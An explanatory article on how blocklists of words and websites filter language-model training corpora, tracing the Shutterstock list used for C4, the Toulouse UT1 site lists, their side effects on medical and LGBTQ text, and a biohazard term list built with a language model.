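# Blocklists in language models: who writes them and what they remove

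## What is a blocklist, and where is it used in making a language model?

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or web addresses that a program checks text against. When the program finds a match, it discards the text or stops it from appearing. Email providers, search engines and internet forums used blocklists against spam and swearing long before today's chatbots existed. Developers of language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them too, to clean the text a model learns from and to block some of its answers.

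The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made in 2019 from a copy of part of the web. One of their rules discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. The stock-photo company Shutterstock had compiled the list to filter its search suggestions, according to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a sample of the pages this rule removed and found pornography, but also pages on medicine, law and same-sex marriage.

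### From web page to answer

Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced C4, estimates that the archive yields about 20 terabytes of text a month. Most of that is menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, so developers filter it heavily. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which a model first learns.

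At this stage, the training program hides part of a passage, has the model guess the missing words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess more likely next time. The model learns its vocabulary, facts and habits of phrasing from the corpus. The developer then trains it again on a smaller set of chosen material. Raffel and colleagues used tasks such as translation and summarising, while chatbot makers use sample conversations and people's ratings of answers. Finally, the developer adds guardrails, which are separate models or rules that check users' prompts and the model's answers while the system is in use.

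Developers can use blocklists at several stages of making and running a language model. The earliest use is to filter web addresses before extracting text from the pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), for example, describes building a multilingual corpus by downloading almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, dropping the addresses that a blocklist marks as adult, and then extracting text from the remaining pages. Developers can also check the extracted text against a word list and drop whole pages or single sentences. Once the model is in use, a guardrail can block a prompt or cut off an answer that contains a listed word.

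A blocklist's effect depends heavily on where it is applied. A guardrail that blocks an answer leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, and the user can often tell that something has intervened. A filter on the training corpus removes text months or years earlier, so the model is never trained on it and people reading the answers can't see that anything is missing.

### Lists of sites

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the fullest public account of a site list. In it, Penedo and colleagues describe the corpus they built for Falcon, a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They identified adult content by web address alone and did not apply word lists to the page text, because C4's list had removed too much legal and medical writing.

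Their list held about 4.6 million sites. In a trial run over 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Blocking by site takes little computation but is imprecise, since one wrong entry can remove thousands of pages. Fewer than 100 wrong entries, among them pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, accounted for a significant part of the matches. The team inspected by hand every site with more than 4,000 matches and removed the harmless ones from the list, but a small site listed by mistake would have stayed on it.

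The same team also blocked Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, because other developers already had those sources in separate collections and the team wanted to spare them duplicates. So blocking a site doesn't always mean objecting to its content.

### What counts as a match

The first design choice for a word list is whether to match a listed word only when it stands alone or also when it appears inside a longer word. Matching inside words causes what programmers call the Scunthorpe problem, after a steel town in Lincolnshire. Helen Zaltzman retells the story in a 2025 episode of her language podcast, *The Allusionist*. In April 1996, a retired steelworker named Doug Blackie tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL. The system rejected his address whenever he entered his town's name, because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. When he entered "Frodingham", the name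 of a neighbouring district, the system accepted the address. AOL suggested that residents spell Scunthorpe as "Sconthorpe" for the time being.

The error has persisted. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* records that in 2020 Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of its trending topics for days, while misspellings of it trended. Zaltzman found subtitles for the film *Legally Blonde* that blanked the first three letters of "associate" and "assignment" but left the word "ass" and some slurs intact.

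Matching only whole words stops a filter from blocking "Scunthorpe", but the filter still blocks harmless uses of a banned word that has two meanings. The programmer Jeff Atwood gives the example of the great tit, a common garden bird, in Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters*. Whole-word matching also misses a banned word that someone has run together with another word.

Penedo and colleagues handled this trade-off by splitting their web address filter into three lists. Words on the first list, such as "groupsex", could only be pornographic, and they blocked an address even when they appeared inside a longer string, because disreputable sites disguise their names. "Ass" was left off this list because it would have blocked addresses containing "Massachusetts". Words on the second list, such as "porn", blocked an address only if they stood alone as whole words. The third list held softer words,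 such as "sex" and "webcam", and an address was blocked only if it contained at least two of them.

When the program finds a match, it can blank out the matched word or drop the sentence, the page or the whole site. Results for one of these choices do not carry over to another. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, flagged individual sentences when they tested the Shutterstock list on newer web text. In C4 a single match removed the whole page, so their removal rates are a poor guide to how many pages C4 lost.

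### One page on its way through C4

For a time, C4's filter code was among the files behind the *Dataset Card for C4* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The code is short enough to follow by hand. The example here is an invented page, a county clerk's guide to marriage licences about 400 words long.

The program first checks that the page is no longer than 190,000 characters, then reads it line by line. It removes the menu bar and the heading because neither ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. It would also remove any line of one or two words. "This site uses cookies." ends in a full stop, but the program removes lines about cookies and privacy policies. If the page had contained a curly bracket, a sign of computer code, the program would have discarded the whole page. The first paragraph, on fees and opening hours, passes these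 checks.

The second paragraph of the page includes the sentence "The county issues licences to same-sex couples on the same terms." The program converts the line to lower case and searches it for any listed word with a character other than a to z on each side. "Sex" is on the list, and here it has a hyphen before it and a space after it, so the program counts a match and discards the whole page, including the fees and opening hours. The page never reaches the remaining tests, which require at least five sentences, remove duplicate text and require a 99% probability that the language is English.

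Small changes would have kept the page from being removed. "Couples of the same gender" does not match "sex", and "Same-sex marriage" would have been harmless in the heading, because the program drops headings before it looks for listed words. "Essex" does not match either. The pattern also requires a character before the word, so it misses a listed word that opens a line. "Sex education is compulsory here." does not get a page removed if it starts a paragraph, but "Is sex education compulsory here?" does.

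None of these differences is related to how offensive the page is. The filter also let through text it was meant to catch. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* cites a *Washington Post* count of more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. Plurals and words that open a line would both get past the pattern, but it is unclear whether they account for the whole count.

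### The arithmetic of one hit

Suppose that each word on a page has the same small chance p of being on the list, whatever the other words are. A page of n words survives only if all n of them miss the list, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. A filter that acts on a single hit therefore removes the page with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives some values, with a two-hit rule for comparison.

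| Chance that a word is listed | Length of page | Removed on one hit | Removed on two hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 400 words | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 words | 39% | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 400 words | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 words | 99% | 96% |

How much text a blocklist removes depends as much on whether the filter drops sentences or whole pages as on how many words match. If each word has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching, a filter that drops only the matching sentence removes about 1% of 20-word sentences, while one that drops the whole page removes 18% of 400-word pages.

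Words on real pages do not occur independently. A page that uses a listed word once will probably use it again, so listed words appear on fewer pages than the formula predicts from an average p. The formula is still right about which pages are most likely to be removed, chiefly long ones. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the word list and got 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so a removed page averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and a surviving one about 430. Some of that gap may come from subject matter, if pornographic stories run long, but a rule that removes a page for one listed word would also tend to remove longer pages.

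A page's chance of removal also depends on p, which varies with the topic and the writer. A clinic's advice on contraception has a higher p than a recipe. So does a court judgment that quotes an insult, or a conversation among people who use a reclaimed slur (an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility). In the table, a tenfold increase in p raises the chance of removal for a page of ordinary length from 2% to 18%. A list can therefore remove one community's writing several times as often as another's, even if no entry names the community.

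### Filters that are not word lists

Developers seldom rely on a word list alone, and the other filters fail in different ways. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of the corpus into eight kinds, two of which are word lists and site lists. Some of the others are choices of source, such as training only on Wikipedia and books, or collecting pages that Reddit users link to with approval.

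A toxicity classifier is a model trained on examples that people labelled as offensive or harmless. It gives each text a score, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Such a model can in principle catch an insult that contains no rude word and keep a medical page that contains several. Its mistakes are harder to find because they show up only in testing, whereas anyone can open a word list and see "sex" on it. Penedo and colleagues also chose not to use classifiers on page text, citing evidence that such classifiers remove too much writing by minorities.

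A quality filter keeps good text, whether or not it is offensive. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, and removed documents that were too unlike them. Other quality filters are simple counting rules. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the rules used for FineWeb, a large English corpus, one of which removes a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. When a model scores the documents, the cut-off greatly affects how much text remains. Of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, 5.4 trillion remain with a minimum educational score of 2, and 1.3 trillion with a minimum of 3.

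A dataset that applies C4's quality rules may not use C4's word list. FineWeb, for example, leaves it out. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists the rules it borrowed from C4, which concern Javascript notices, cookie statements, short documents, placeholder text and curly brackets. *GneissWeb* describes FineWeb as applying all of C4's quality rules except the one on end punctuation, so a reader might think the word list was included.

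Unlike all of these, a guardrail works on prompts and answers after training. It may use a word list, a classifier or both. Its developer can change it in an afternoon, whereas putting pages back into a pretraining corpus doesn't affect a model until someone trains it again.

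## Who wrote the list that filtered C4?

The list that Google used to filter C4 began at Shutterstock in 2012. Tom Simonite traced its history in the WIRED article *AI and the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2021). Dan McCormick, who led Shutterstock's engineers, wanted to keep obscenities out of the suggestions that appear as a customer types in the search box. He and some colleagues started with the seven words that the comedian George Carlin said nobody could use on television. They added others from memory and searched the web for slang they didn't know. They published a first version with 342 entries and asked for additions. By 2021 the English list had grown to 403, partly through suggestions from outside the company.

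### A question about suggestions

Shutterstock writes in the notes accompanying the list that its staff asked about each word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company concedes that the answers are subjective best guesses that vary with culture and language.

This is a sensible question for a search box. Users don't ask for suggestions, which may appear on a screen that colleagues can see, and withholding one does almost no harm. A customer who needs a picture for an article about breastfeeding can still type "nipple" in full. Staff could therefore add any word they had doubts about and expect no complaints.

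A blocklist has different consequences when it is used to choose what a language model reads. The model can't learn from a page that the filter discards, whereas someone searching a photo library can still type a word that the search box doesn't suggest. A page also provides much more context for judging a word than a search box does. And plenty of text is worth learning from even though it contains words a photo library would never suggest, such as a judgment in a rape case or a leaflet on sexually transmitted infections.

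### How Google came to use it

Google built C4 to train T5, a research model it released in 2019. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, explains in half a sentence why offensive text should be removed. It says that much scraped text is "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", and gives offensive language, placeholder text and source code as examples. The tasks were standard tests: translating English into German, French and Romanian, summarising news stories, answering questions about a passage, and solving short puzzles about the meaning of sentences.

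So the team's stated reason was usefulness. They grouped obscene pages with pages of "lorem ipsum" and did not mention protecting users. That argument is fair for a model that only has to do well on those tests, but much weaker for a chatbot that people ask about contraception or the history of a slur. The team also named the list and linked to it in a footnote without giving a reason for picking it over any other.

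Will Orr got a fuller explanation in July 2022, when he interviewed one of C4's creators for Knowing Machines. The team wanted a corpus that anyone could use, and Google's lawyers had to approve it. The lawyers ruled out Google's own copy of the web, so the team used Common Crawl. Google also would not let the team publish its own exclusion list. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They were short of time and reluctant to decide for everyone else what counts as good web content. A public list let them leave that decision to whoever had written it.

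The creator called the list "the best bad option", the filtering "bone-headed", and the loss of text by and about marginalised people "somewhat expected but not intended". Shutterstock's staff had guessed which words would be embarrassing in a search box. Google's engineers used their list unchanged, and nobody ever decided which words should disqualify a page from training.

A second account makes the choice sound more deliberate. In Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content*, the neuroscientist Ev Nichols writes that a former Google employee who worked on C4 told *Nature* that the team picked the list because it was "overly conservative". This is second-hand, but it fits Orr's interview. Common Crawl supplies far more text than the team needed, and removing too much is an easy precaution when the final tests don't measure what was removed.

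The team's published code made the effect of the list hard to see. In the version on Hugging Face, one setting turns off all the cleaning, including the word list and the removal of duplicates. A researcher who wanted to leave out only the list had to change the code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, later released a version of C4 made without the list, and Dodge and colleagues studied that version.

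Later models also relied on C4, either directly or through T5. According to Knowing Machines, C4 made up 12.5% of the training corpus of LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model, and Google used T5 inside Imagen, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Autostraddle notes that Meta also trained its Llama model partly on C4. The list had already filtered the C4 text used for these models, whether or not their developers ever looked at the list.

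### What is on the list

Dodge and colleagues take "offensive language", the filter's target, to include hateful, toxic, obscene, sexual and lewd text. Most of the list's entries are about sex, and only a small minority are slurs. The table sorts the English entries roughly by kind and gives examples of harmless pages that C4's rule would discard.

| Kind of entry | Examples | Harmless pages that use the words |
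|---|---|---|
| Sexual acts and pornography | "porn", "orgasm", "threesome", a great deal of slang | Sex education, film reviews, research on pornography |
| Anatomy and bodily fluids | "nipple", "vagina", "rectum", "semen" | Advice on breastfeeding, cancer screening, fertility |
| Sexual crimes | "rape", "incest" | Court reports, support for victims |
| Everyday swearing | "bastard", "bullshit", "sucks" | Novels, interviews, product reviews |
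| Slurs | Insults for Black, Jewish, Latino, gay and disabled people, among others | Histories of racism, conversations that use a reclaimed slur |
| Far-right symbols and slogans | "swastika", "white power" | Histories of Nazism, guides to Hindu temples |
| Fragments of phrases | "big black", "girl on", "tied up" | A lost-dog notice, a sailing diary |

The list's purpose is clearest from its fragments. "Girl on" isn't obscene, but it makes sense as the start of a query that the search box might complete in an embarrassing way. C4's program applied the fragments to finished pages, as it did every other entry, so it removed any page containing "big black", even in a phrase like "a big black dog".

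Some of the 403 entries are spelling variants. "Doggy style" appears with and without the space, and with both "doggy" and "doggie", but the list includes "swastika" without its plural. Contributors added forms as they thought of them, and nobody seems to have made the entries consistent afterward.

The English list includes "gay sex" but not "gay", "lesbian" or "queer" on their own, so a page can use all three words without being removed. Writers often misreport the entries connected with LGBTQ people. Nichols, for example, read through the English entries and names "gay" as one of them.

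The entry "gay sex" had no effect on C4, because the filter already removed any page containing "sex" as a separate word. The people who wrote the list still thought sex between men or between women needed its own entry, and they wrote none for "straight sex".

The entry for "homoerotic", by contrast, removes pages that nothing else on the list would catch, such as an essay on Caravaggio's paintings or Walt Whitman's poems. The list also has "erotic", but the program would not find that inside the longer word. The entry for "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, also removes pages that the other entries would miss.

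### The objections of 2021

The best-known criticism of the list appeared in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that ever larger language models carry neglected risks. They accept that the list may work against pornography and some hate speech, but object that discarding every page containing "twink" also weakens the influence of websites that LGBTQ people built for themselves, where people reclaim slurs and describe their own lives in a good light. Without those pages, a larger share of a model's training text about a group comes from people outside it.

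An essay in Startwords, a digital humanities journal from Princeton, points out that a filter removing every page that contains a word also removes criticism of that word. An article explaining why a slur is hurtful usually has to print it, while someone using the slur as an insult can misspell it or express the same contempt in words that aren't on any list.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues based their argument on the list's entries and the filter's rule, without counting any pages. Their reasoning shows that the filter must remove some writing by and for LGBTQ people, but not how much, or whether it removes a larger share of that writing than of other writing. Dodge and colleagues took up those questions a few weeks later by measuring what the filter removed.

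William Agnew, one of Dodge's co-authors, had already criticised the list in Simonite's article. He said that many of the words are often used to insult people but can be perfectly appropriate, depending on the context and the speaker. A program that matches strings of letters can't detect either, however long or short the list is, so the criticism applies to the method as much as to Shutterstock's choice of words.

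Agnew is also an organiser of Queer in AI, a volunteer group with about 870 members in more than 47 countries. During one of the group's workshops, a blocklist in the chat program Rocket.Chat stopped people from writing "queer", so they could not type the name of the event. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), the group's account of its own work, records that conference chat software also blocked "lesbian".

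Simonite discusses the Shutterstock list in the same article, but attributes this blocking to a different public list of the same kind. Neither word is on the English version of the Shutterstock list. The incident is good evidence of what happens when a company installs a ready-made list without reading it, but it doesn't show what the filter removed from C4.

### Who else used it, and who looks after it

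Shutterstock released the list under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it as long as they credit the company. Programmers used it for small jobs. A plug-in for web pages uses it to hide swearing. Arena Metrics, which runs polls and surveys, uses it to keep obscenities out of the answers. Volunteers on OpenStreetMap, the free map that anyone can edit, have a tool that checks changed place names against the list.

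Most of these uses resemble the original one. They involve short pieces of text that strangers will see, and a person can usually correct a mistake. If the map tool flags a village because its name matches a word on the list, a volunteer can dismiss the flag. C4's program went through hundreds of millions of pages, and nobody checked the matches.

Copies of the list also become outdated. The maintainers of one small word-list project learned that their file came from the web plug-in, whose own file was an outdated version of Shutterstock's list. Correcting the original would not have changed either copy. Removing a word from the list today also doesn't restore the pages that were filtered out of C4.

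Shutterstock told Simonite that the list was no longer a company project. It is now on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account LDNOOBW, named after the initials of the list's title. The account also holds a package for using the list in JavaScript programs and a copy of someone else's profanity filter. The footnote in the T5 paper already points to this address. The company's copyright notice stops at 2020, and the person who compiled a successor list says they did so because nobody maintains the original any more.

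IFTAS, a non-profit that helps volunteer moderators on social networks such as Mastodon, still includes the list in a guide to word lists, with a warning about unintended consequences in any language. IFTAS suggests using such lists to restrict posts or flag them for a person to review, and to screen new usernames. Flagging posts is safer than restricting them because a moderator can read each post before acting.

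### The versions in other languages

Shutterstock asked the public for words, particularly in languages other than English, and the list now comes in 28 versions. These include separate files for the French of France and of Quebec, and files for two invented languages, Esperanto and Klingon. There is no file for Bengali, Urdu, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Swahili. Coverage depended on who volunteered and had little to do with how many people speak a language.

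The volunteers' files also vary widely in length. The successor list absorbed the originals and added to them, yet it has only 31 entries for Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, and 33 for Klingon, so the original files for both must have been about that short or shorter. With so few entries, one badly chosen word can account for much of what a filter removes.

The C4 code on Hugging Face can fetch any of these files, because it picks the list by language code. But all the ready-made settings are for English, and the matching rule only makes sense for English. The program treats any character other than the letters a to z as the edge of a word. Every Russian letter counts as an edge, so the program finds listed words inside longer ones and the Scunthorpe problem returns. If the Russian swearword "бля" were on the list, a page containing "сабля", the word for a sabre, would fail the filter.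 Accented letters cause the same trouble in French or Czech, though less often.

Chinese and Japanese are also difficult to filter because neither puts spaces between words. This version of the code has no exceptions for them. It would hardly have needed any, because it also drops every line that doesn't end in a Western punctuation mark, and Chinese and Japanese sentences end in a small circle.

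The code Google's engineers later wrote for mC4, a multilingual counterpart to C4, exempts a few Chinese and Japanese blocklist entries that appear constantly in ordinary text. One is the Chinese character 性, which means "sex" but also forms part of the words for "woman" (女性) and "possibility" (可能性), and often works like the English suffix "-ness" or "-ity", so exempting it was plainly right. The engineers made no such exception for English, although "sex" is nearly as ordinary in phrases like "same-sex marriage" and "sex discrimination".

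### The successor

An enthusiast has since compiled a much larger list under nearly the same name, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. It merges Shutterstock's files with many other profanity lists from around the web, some of them also abandoned. According to its description, it covers 75 languages and more than 50,000 words. The description's counts for each language add up to about 77,000, excluding the alternative files for spellings that replace letters with numbers.

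English, Polish and Russian account for about 45% of that total. English has 12,996 entries, about 32 times as many as Shutterstock's list, largely because people keep inventing spellings to get past filters. Polish has 12,639, mostly because the compiler wrote out the different grammatical endings. German has 685. Cebuano, which millions of people speak in the Philippines, has 18, and Tetum, an official language of East Timor, has 11. A filter that used these files would be far stricter in some languages than in others, for reasons unrelated to how people swear in them.

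Despite its extra length, the English list wouldn't necessarily remove 32 times as many pages, because odd spellings are rare and a page that contains one often contains the ordinary spelling too. Common words cause most of the removals, and a merged list collects them from all its sources, including lists written for a children's game or a company's comment section.

The compiler seems aware of this and keeps a separate file of 51 frequent words whose place on a profanity list is doubtful. The file translates them into many of the languages and gives each a label, such as medicine and anatomy, religion, politics, history or sexual orientation. None of these words is in the main files, so a developer has to add them deliberately. Shutterstock's list did not separate doubtful words from the rest.

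By design, the files for other languages leave out any word that is already in the English file. A developer who filters German text with the German file alone will miss the English swearwords that Germans use.

The compiler asks native speakers to review the files, which suggests that for many languages none has yet done so. In the notes, the compiler also advises against removing a page because of a single word, as Google did with the original list, and recommends treating a match as one sign of quality among several or using the words to help train a classifier.

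## Who writes the lists in use today?

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports and concluded that makers of language models have mostly stopped explaining how they keep harmful text out of training. They started with reports on models that did well on public leaderboards, added papers that those reports cited, and searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "stereotype". The table shows the eight kinds of method they found, with a last row for models whose reports mention none. Some models appear twice.

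| Method | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Trains only on material such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| Seeded documents | Collects pages by a rule of thumb, such as Reddit users' upvotes | GPT-3, MPT-7B, Mamba |
| Quality filter | Keeps text that resembles a trusted reference | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a model scores as offensive | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
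| Word lists and other rules | Removes text that matches a word or pattern | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Site list | Removes pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Applies its own policy and judges the result itself | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |
| None mentioned | | GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral, Nova |

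Only three models appear in the row for word lists and one in the row for site lists, and both counts are probably too low. Ten entries in the survey fall in the last row, and their makers may well use lists without mentioning them. Developers also tend to describe the cleaning in a separate paper about the corpus. For example, the survey puts DeepMind's Gopher under quality filters, but *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that Gopher's makers also used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit search results.

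According to the survey, developers became more open about their filtering and then less so. The makers of early models such as BERT took text from sources that researchers already trusted, and didn't check it for harmful content. Some later teams published both their filters and their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier credit this openness to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although C4, one of their examples, predates the paper by two years. Recent developers still fill in the standard documentation forms, but only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and its report on Gemini mentions filtering "based on our policies". Neither phrase identifies the words or sites Google excluded, or who chose them.

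### The site lists from Toulouse

Site lists are easier to trace to their writers, because several open corpora take theirs from the same collection, known as UT1. Université Toulouse Capitole, in France, publishes the collection, and Fabrice Prigent maintains it, updating the lists two or three times a week. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduces the OSCAR 22.01 corpus, explains that schools are the usual users of the lists.

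In 2005 the university was using the lists on its own network. *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), a set of slides from the French computer-security association OSSIR, gives the reasons: the network served 20,000 people, some of them minors, and unwanted sites took up 30% of its capacity. The university's databases held 604,000 entries and grew by 50 to 200 a day. In one week the filter blocked 8,876 requests for adult pages. Users asked for ten sites to be exempted that week, and the university received about one complaint a week.

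The university also let staff bypass the filter by switching to a connection that blocked only spyware. The slides advise wide access for universities, less for companies and least for schools and homes, and warn that the same method will give different results in each setting. A corpus builder who downloads the lists applies a network manager's choices in a setting the slides don't cover. The builder also doesn't receive the complaints a network manager would, because nobody runs into a blocked page in a training corpus.

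The adult list has many authors. In the notes that accompany the files, Prigent (2020) names its sources as a robot, outside databases, personal additions and contributions from more than a dozen volunteers. One of the scripts supplied with the lists searches a network's log for suspicious addresses that its users have visited. Prigent asks anyone who finds a mistake to send an email. The adult list held about two million sites at the time of those notes, roughly 3.7 million records by the time of OSCAR 22.01 and 4.6 million by late 2024, far too many for one person to check by hand.

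The French state has treated the Toulouse lists as an authority. In December 2010 the Socialist deputy Glavany asked the education minister about a commercial filter with a secret list (*Question écrite n° 96992*). Glavany had heard that it blocked teenagers from the websites of the family planning service, gay associations and a condom manufacturer. The ministry replied eleven months later that it recommended no particular software and that head teachers set the policy for their schools. It pointed to the Toulouse lists as a recognised national reference, with an online form for requesting additions and removals. Public lists with a correction form are clearly better than a secret list, though they help only people who know that a site is listed.

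### What the categories contain

A corpus builder has to decide which of the Toulouse lists to use. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a daily-updated copy of the collection, had 65 categories in late 2024. They include malware, gambling and drugs, but also banks, cookery, astrology, manga and news (4,574 sites). A school might block games during lessons, and an office might block shopping.

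Some of the categories are not meant for blocking. One holds 75 sites suitable for children under ten, and another holds 2,904 educational sites that a library might want to allow. A third holds 20 sites about sex education that a filter could mistake for pornography, so the maintainers know about this error, but 20 sites can't cover much of the sex education material on the web.

For RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, Penedo and colleagues chose ten categories for the blocklist. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* gives their sizes in an appendix. The adult category had 4,516,478 entries, about 99% of the total, and phishing and malware sites made up most of the rest. The category for hate, racism and other aggression had 390 entries. The list hardly covers hateful writing, so a developer who wants to keep out racist text needs another tool.

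One candidate is Hatebase, a database of hateful terms in many languages that users helped compile. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues used a collection of hate speech to make a shorter, public version. Stranisci and Hardmeier included that version in their experiments on filtering, but their survey does not link it to any particular model or show that model makers clean their corpora with it.

### How builders change and pass on the lists

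Teams that start from the Toulouse lists (UT1) don't all block the same sites. Penedo and colleagues removed popular sites that were on the adult list by mistake, but only from their own copy. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a team that added sites because UT1 contained too few Japanese ones. The team also blocked any site where the names of dating services or certain banned expressions appeared on more than a small share of pages. They set the thresholds by hand, preferring to block too much, and they say the resulting list includes many harmless sites.

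More recent projects still use the collection. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning web text that rejects any page whose site appears in one of the Toulouse categories, then checks the page's address against three lists of bad words. In a sample from a 2025 crawl, the site list removed 0.26% of the text and the word lists together removed 0.08%. Using all 65 categories would have excluded thousands of newspapers and tens of thousands of shops, so the low figure suggests that the pipeline's makers loaded only some of the categories.

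*Octen-WebGR* (2026) applies the lists at a different point, to the addresses that a search model can return. The model answers a query by producing a web address from memory. Before release, the team removed 5.3 million addresses, or 2.6%, from the table of addresses available to the larger version of the model. The Toulouse adult list accounted for most of these. The team also used four other Toulouse categories, a separate list of malware addresses, and a check for email addresses and passwords. The team found that the removed addresses were the right answer to 1.2% of searches for a specific site, and that removing them would lower the share of queries for which the model's first answer was right from 59.6% to 58.7%.

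Other developers inherit a site list without choosing one. The makers of FineWeb reused part of RefinedWeb's procedure, including the step that removes adult sites with a blocklist. *FineWeb2* starts from the same step, and *GneissWeb* starts from FineWeb. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, then used FineWeb2 as one source for a model that covers 34 European languages. They applied their own site lists, but other people's lists had already removed pages from the text.

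Someone who trains on one of these corpora has to follow citations back through several papers to find out who decided what to block. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety tools, warns that whoever filters or manipulates public data can influence models that other people train on it, without those people knowing. The Toulouse lists are not evidence that anyone intended to do this, but the chain from RefinedWeb to TildeOpen shows how one filtering decision can carry over into later projects.

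### Leaving the choice to the user

RedPajama-v2 avoids much of this problem by deleting nothing. Its makers released text from 84 Common Crawl snapshots with labels based on the filters used for C4, RefinedWeb and other corpora. The labels include a count of words on the Shutterstock list and a mark for sites in the Toulouse collection. A developer can ignore these, remove a page at the first match, or set a limit based on the page's length. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus as a resource for experimenting with filters, not a dataset to train on as is.

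This makes the choice visible and reversible. A developer who finds that a filter has removed too many medical pages can restore them.

The labels also make it easy to repeat an old decision. RedPajama's makers left the filtering decision open, and the makers of Lucie, an open multilingual model that uses RedPajama's web text, decided much as Google's engineers had in 2019. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that they dropped every address that carried the Toulouse mark and then applied C4's filters, including the rule that removes pages containing toxic words. Dodge and colleagues had reported the side effects of that rule four years earlier.

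### A word list written by a language model

A newer kind of list covers hazardous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to make models that know little about biological threats and are hard to teach about them. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a user can retrain such a model and undo its safety training. If the model never learned the material, the user should have less to recover by retraining it.

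The team started with 15,231 scientific papers that specialists had selected as related to biological threats. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, to extract scientific terms from each paper that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then used Llama again to confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they compared the selected papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the selected ones. The finished list had 6,178 terms.

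A language model, Llama, proposed the entries, and people chose the papers, the instructions and the cut-off. Llama's selection was not especially strict. The team published a random sample of 100 entries, which contains many names of viruses and laboratory materials, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", terms that appear in ordinary writing about health.

In the full procedure, only documents with at least two listed terms go to a second check by ModernBERT, a small classifier that the team had trained to tell the hazardous papers from other text. The program removes a document only if the classifier's score is above a threshold. About 92% of the web documents had too few matches to need this check, so the procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

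The main experiments relied on the word list more heavily than this design suggests. In the first and longest stage of training, the two filtered models discussed in most detail learned from web text filtered by the list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. The second check was used for only one of the two models, and only in the final stage, where it reduced the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5%.

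On a set of labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of those on hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. The test was harder than ordinary web text in one respect, because many of the harmless documents were biology papers or pages that the list had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate in the training corpus, but they concluded from a small random sample of removed documents that mistakes were probably common.

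Despite both checks, the procedure removed some documents by mistake, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. It also removed translation exercises, possibly because the team had trained the classifier only on English. A second check can repeat the word list's errors, particularly when its threshold is set to remove anything remotely doubtful, as it was here.

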